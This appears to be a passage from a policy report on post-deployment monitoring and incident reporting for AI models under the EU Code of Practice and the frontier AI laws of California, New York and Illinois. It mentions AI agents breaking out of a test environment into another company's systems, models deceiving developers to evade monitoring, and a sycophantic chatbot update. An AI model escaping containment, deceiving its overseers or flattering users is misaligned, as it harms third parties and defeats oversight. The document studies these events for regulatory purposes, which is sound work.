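| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of these signs with the help of mental health experts and used them to analyse real traffic. It warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when the signs are so rare. If a detector wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000 and only 0.05% of users are at risk, it will flag about 0.15% of users, and two-thirds of those flagged will be false alarms. Outsiders would need the detector's error rates to know how much this affects OpenAI's figures.

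The estimates also can't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal, and some of them may have turned to the chatbot because they were already distressed. OpenAI published no comparison with similar people who don't use it.

Even so, a test before release could easily have missed these people. A random sample of 1,000 weekly users would have about an even chance of including no one with signs of psychosis or mania. The figures would be more useful if OpenAI recalculated them every week using the same definitions. If the share of users with signs of suicidal intent rose from 0.15% to 0.18% after an update, that would be 240,000 more people, and the company could see the increase within days. Comparing users who had received the update with those who had not would then help show whether the update caused the increase. None of the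 frontier laws requires developers to publish weekly figures like these.

### Monitoring under the EU Code

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to monitor a model from the day it goes on the market until they withdraw it. The monitoring must help them judge whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable under their own risk tiers, and whether their report to the AI Office needs an update. They must also use their best efforts to gather evidence for their forecasts of when future models will reach higher tiers.

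A company that runs products on its own model must monitor the model as part of those products, so OpenAI's monitoring has to include ChatGPT. This duty comes closer to covering real use than anything the Code requires before release.

The company chooses how to do the monitoring. The Code gives eleven examples, and developers must take them into account but don't have to use any particular one. They include:

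- collecting feedback from users and offering anonymous reporting channels
- paying people who find faults
- talking regularly with the people whom the model affects
- watching public forums, social media and known malware for patterns of use
- analysing logs of inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy
- supporting studies by universities, civil society or regulators

A developer could use this list to build a very good monitoring programme, with a panel of regular users and yearly studies by outside psychologists, or it could just read complaints and scan hacker forums. As with evaluation before release, a developer might gather very little information about effects on people.

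Like the duties to test, the duty to monitor covers only risks the developer has identified as systemic, so a company that has decided emotional dependence isn't a systemic risk doesn't have to monitor it. But the Code requires developers to consider monitoring results, serious incidents and near misses whenever they compile their list of possible risks. A run of reports about users in psychiatric crisis should therefore make the company reconsider its decision, and it could then have to test for a harm it had left out.

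#### Access for outside evaluators

Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing the version with the fewest safeguards lets evaluators find out what the model could do if someone got past them. Developers do not have to provide this access for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

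The evaluators get access to the model but not to records of its use. They could rerun the virology questions or look for new ways to make the model write malware, but they couldn't find out how many people rely on it for company or whether users became more isolated after an update. So outside access under Measure 3.5 is mostly a second round of capability testing, although an evaluator could recruit volunteers and watch them use the model.

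The quality of that second round will depend on terms the Code leaves open. The Code calls for "appropriate" access to models in these evaluations without saying what this means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, little technical information and only days to work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

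Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send questions and read answers. At the next, they can also see some of the model's internal workings, and at the highest they can examine all of them and retrain the model. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but makes leaks of trade secrets more damaging. The proposal concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, mainly before release. It also says that evaluators need stable access to a version after the company has replaced it, because otherwise nobody can repeat their tests. This matters at least as much after release. A researcher who wanted to study the sycophantic GPT-4o update in May 2025 would have found it already withdrawn.

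#### When a developer must reassess its model

Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its Model Report, in which it explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, when it has reasonable grounds to believe this explanation no longer holds. These grounds can include new abilities or tools, a serious incident, better test methods and a material change in how people use the model. If the developer changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish a full new assessment before releasing the change.

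For its most capable models, a developer must in any case send an updated report at least every six months. It may skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The first exemption does not depend on use, so the six-monthly report would not be due even if the number of teenagers who talk to an unchanged model every night rose from 100,000 to 10 million. The general duty might still apply, but only if the developer concluded that this growth materially undermined its case that the risks were acceptable.

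A small change to a chatbot's personality could escape in a similar way. OpenAI expected its sycophantic update to be fairly subtle, and a developer that expects a subtle change has little reason to think its earlier explanation no longer holds.

### Reporting incidents to the AI Office

Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice* covers serious incidents, and its deadlines depend on the type of harm. The clock starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

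| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must report if its model directly or indirectly led to the harm, or if it suspects so "with reasonable likelihood". The initial report describes what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the developer is doing about it. Follow-up reports are due at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, and describe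 any related patterns the developer has noticed, such as a series of near misses.

Under the Code, companies must search for incidents in sources such as police reports, news, social media and research papers. They must also make it easier for users and business customers to report incidents to them or to the authorities. The Code doesn't specify how thorough the search must be.

These duties cover more harms than the duties to test. If a chatbot encouraged even one man's delusions until he needed hospital treatment, its developer would have to report this within 15 days of learning of its model's role, even if it had never treated mental health as a systemic risk. The case of the tenant who paid an extra month's rent would probably not qualify, since her loss isn't serious harm to property, and neither would that of a user who gradually lost touch with his family without becoming ill. Incident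 reports suit harms with a date and a victim, so slow changes across many people need the kind of monitoring that OpenAI's estimates illustrate.

### Reporting in California, New York and Illinois

In the findings of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), legislators wrote that incident reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence". The duty they then created covers only a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

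- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

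New York and Illinois adopted the same four categories but set shorter deadlines. California gives developers 15 days after they discover an incident, while New York will give them 72 hours after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this as an improvement on California's law, which it is, because a company can't put off the deadline by continuing to investigate what it already has good reason to believe. Illinois also allows 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and developers there must notify both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general. All three states require developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

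The reports can be very short. The states ask for the date, why the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Developers may add information later but do not have to supply a root-cause analysis like the one in the Code.

A missed report can cost a large developer up to $1 million in California. The maximum rises to $3 million for later violations in New York and, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, in Illinois. Smaller frontier developers in California and New York have the same duty to report, but the penalty provisions mention only large developers.

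The public will see little of these reports. All three states exempt them from freedom of information laws and will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois. CalMatters points out that readers of California's report won't learn which models pose a threat. If only a few companies report two or three incidents between them, officials may have to leave out almost everything useful to keep those companies anonymous.

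### Which harms trigger a report

The European and American duties differ more in the harms they cover than in their deadlines. The table applies them to six hypothetical events.

| Event | EU Code | The three states |
|---|---|---|
| A user dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him | Yes | Probably not |
| A user develops a serious mental illness to which a chatbot contributed | Yes | No |
| A model rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity, in breach of EU law | Yes | No |
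| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Yes | No |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's systems, and nobody is hurt | Yes, if the breach is serious | Only if the break-in falls into one of the four categories |
| A model disables its developer's monitoring by deception, and no harm follows | Probably not | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

It is doubtful whether the state laws cover the suicide, because a chatbot that gives terrible replies isn't obviously out of its developer's control. A lawyer might argue that it is if the developer had trained it not to give such replies, but the statutes don't define "loss of control".

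The fourth row is the strangest because the states require no report under the weights category until someone is injured or killed, even though a stolen frontier model could help criminals for years. California's legislators used a slightly broader definition, under which property damage is enough, in the part of the law that protects employees, but that definition doesn't govern what companies must report.

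The last row shows an advantage of the American approach. Officials ought to hear about it when a model deceives its developer, because the deception is a warning before anyone is hurt. Under the Code, such an event might count only as a near miss, which developers must consider in their own assessments but don't have to report separately.

### The first year

It is too early to judge how well the reporting duties work. California's duty has applied since January 2026, but the state's first public summary is not due until 2027. California's emergency services office has opened a portal where developers and the public can report confidentially, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Reporting in New York and Illinois starts on 1 January 2027.

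It is unclear whether the Californian definition would have covered the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody died or was injured, and no damage near $1 billion came to light, so only the fourth category could have applied. Under that category, OpenAI would have had to report the attack if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, the test had not been designed to provoke this, and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A cautious company would report it anyway, but a reporting duty has a serious gap if it leaves this much doubt about whether it covers an attack on another company by hundreds of AI agents.

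The Code deals with such an attack more directly by listing cyberattacks among the serious breaches that developers must report within five days. Its signatories also promised to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes the period before release. However, the Code can't extend the AI Act, which may not cover accidents in laboratory testing. In November the AI Office was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, so anything they had reported by then had not given officials a full picture.

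In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment the same month, Singer and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve. That makes it more urgent for California to decide how officials should sort incident reports.

Under all these duties, a company can report only what it knows. A developer that studies its users closely will find more incidents, send more reports and attract more questions than a rival that doesn't. Its reports could also help people who sue it. Unless regulators check companies' records or hear from other sources, these duties give developers a reason to monitor less.

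### What drug regulators do differently

Drug regulators have dealt with these problems for decades, because a trial with 3,000 patients can't rule out a side effect that harms one patient in 2,000. In the United States, a drug company must report a serious and unexpected adverse event within 15 days, whether or not it believes the drug was responsible. Under the Code, a developer must report a harm only if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to it. Regulators could drop that condition for deaths and psychiatric emergencies that occur soon after heavy chatbot use, but they would then receive many reports of unrelated events.

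Incident counts also mean little without the number of people who used the product. If a chatbot with a billion users is the subject of 50 reports and one with 20 million users is the subject of five, the smaller one has five times as many reports per user. European drug companies must include sales figures and an estimate of how many people took the drug in their regular safety reports. The Code and the American states require incident reports, but these include no user numbers. A developer could easily supply monthly users, hours of use and rough age groups.

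Even without a denominator, regulators can look for unusual patterns. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that link one product to one type of harm and *b* is the number of other reports about that product. The corresponding numbers for all other products are *c* and *d*. If 40 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot concern mania, compared with 90 of 9,000 reports about all the others, the ratio is 4% divided by 1%, or 4. Officials can use a result like this to decide what to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot causes mania, since a single newspaper story can prompt dozens of reports. Officials would need one database with the same categories for every company. The AI Office could build one from the reports it receives, while the American states would have to combine theirs.

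But voluntary reports miss most cases. In a review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir (2006) found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported, even though doctors know the system exists. People harmed by a chatbot may be even less likely to report it, because many won't connect the harm with the chatbot, and some will believe it is the only one who understands them.

The US Food and Drug Administration therefore also runs its own searches for harm. Through its Sentinel system, the agency sends the same question to many insurers and healthcare organisations. Each analyses its own records and returns mostly summary results, so the agency rarely needs to see individual patients' records. An AI regulator could similarly ask every large chatbot company what share of its users talked to the product for more than two hours a day in March, and what share of those users showed signs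 of suicidal intent before and after an update.

The comparison is imperfect because an insurer's records show that a patient had a heart attack, while a chatbot company's records show only what people typed. A user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another product or died. To connect use with health, researchers would need volunteers who agree to link their conversations to medical records or regular questionnaires. A chatbot can also change from one month to the next, while a drug stays the same, so a report about a chatbot is of little use unless it identifies the version. Most users don't know the version, but the company can look it up.

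### Access to usage data

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should collect and connect data on which products use a model, how people use those products, and incidents and wider effects. Each kind of data has limited value on its own. For example, if a health agency sees more people with eating disorders and a developer sees more conversations about extreme diets, neither can tell whether the two are related. An official who could compare the timing, places and age groups would at least know whether to commission a study.

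The obvious objection is privacy. People tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and crimes, and a government that could read those conversations would have an unusually intrusive surveillance tool. Aggregate data reduces the danger. Anthropic's Clio system, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, has an AI model summarise conversations without private details and group similar ones together. It then discards groups with too few people, so analysts see a topic such as "advice after a divorce" and its share of use, but not the conversations.

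Leaving small groups out of the analysis protects users' privacy but can hide rare harms. If a system drops every group with fewer than 1,000 people, analysts will miss 300 users whom a chatbot is encouraging to stop taking their medication. A regulator could allow a few cleared researchers to examine such cases under supervision, as some statistical agencies do with tax and health records. This intrusion would be much easier to justify for a specific danger to life than for a general interest in how people use chatbots.

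The EU's Digital Services Act already has a procedure for this kind of access. Under Article 40, vetted researchers can obtain internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A company may ask officials to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets. The Act's heaviest duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027, so researchers may soon try to use Article 40 to study it. However, there is still a dispute over whether ChatGPT's designation under the Act covers only search or also the conversations in which people look for comfort.

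A legal right of access may not be enough by itself. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the same Act, partly because it had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

Researchers can sometimes get conversations without the company's help. Zhao and colleagues (2024) collected about a million for WildChat by offering free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their conversations. Users can also download their chat histories and give them to a study. Volunteers differ from other users, and people with the most painful histories may be the least willing to share them. But this method lets researchers ask participants what they did after each conversation, which the company's records can't show.

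### Protecting people who report problems

An outside researcher who probes a model for faults may break the company's terms of use, which often prohibit attempts to get around safeguards. The company could close the researcher's account or even sue. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI companies should adopt practices that software companies have used for years. It proposes a standard form and rules of conduct for reporting flaws; programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action; and a shared system that passes each report to everyone it concerns, because a trick that gets around one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models.

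Measure 3.5 provides part of this protection. A signatory may not take legal or technical action against its independent outside evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The signatory may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without their permission, so it can't just teach a model to pass them.

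The wording seems to protect only evaluators the company has given access to. A graduate student who finds a dangerous flaw through an ordinary account could not safely rely on it, and neither could a journalist who poses as a 13-year-old to see how a companion chatbot responds. Longpre and colleagues would protect such people if they followed the rules. A safe harbour that requires prompt reporting and forbids harm to others would give little protection to criminals who call themselves researchers, which a company might fear.

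The frontier laws in California and Illinois protect insiders instead. California prohibits a developer from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to responsible colleagues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. These protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company psychologist who found that its chatbot was making users more isolated would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and making users more isolated may not be illegal.

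### Models that anyone can download

Most of these methods assume that the developer runs the model on its own computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy, remove its safeguards and use it in private. The developer has no conversation logs from these copies, doesn't know how many people use them and can't withdraw them. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one copy may sit unused while another serves a million customers.

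The Code's duty to monitor ends when the developer stops making the model available, even though copies may remain in use for years. Until then, the developer can watch public forums, ask the larger businesses that run the model to report incidents, and examine modified versions that people share online. These methods are more likely to uncover a popular tool for making fake nude images than one person's harmful relationship with a private chatbot.

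With open weights, though, outside researchers can examine a model's internal workings without asking permission, keep a version indefinitely and repeat one another's tests, and no company can close their accounts. The Code accepts publishing the weights as a way to give evaluators access. But a model that is the easiest to test for this reason can also be the hardest to monitor, because a regulator would have to learn what happens to its users from the companies that build products on it. Most of those companies are too small for any frontier law to cover.
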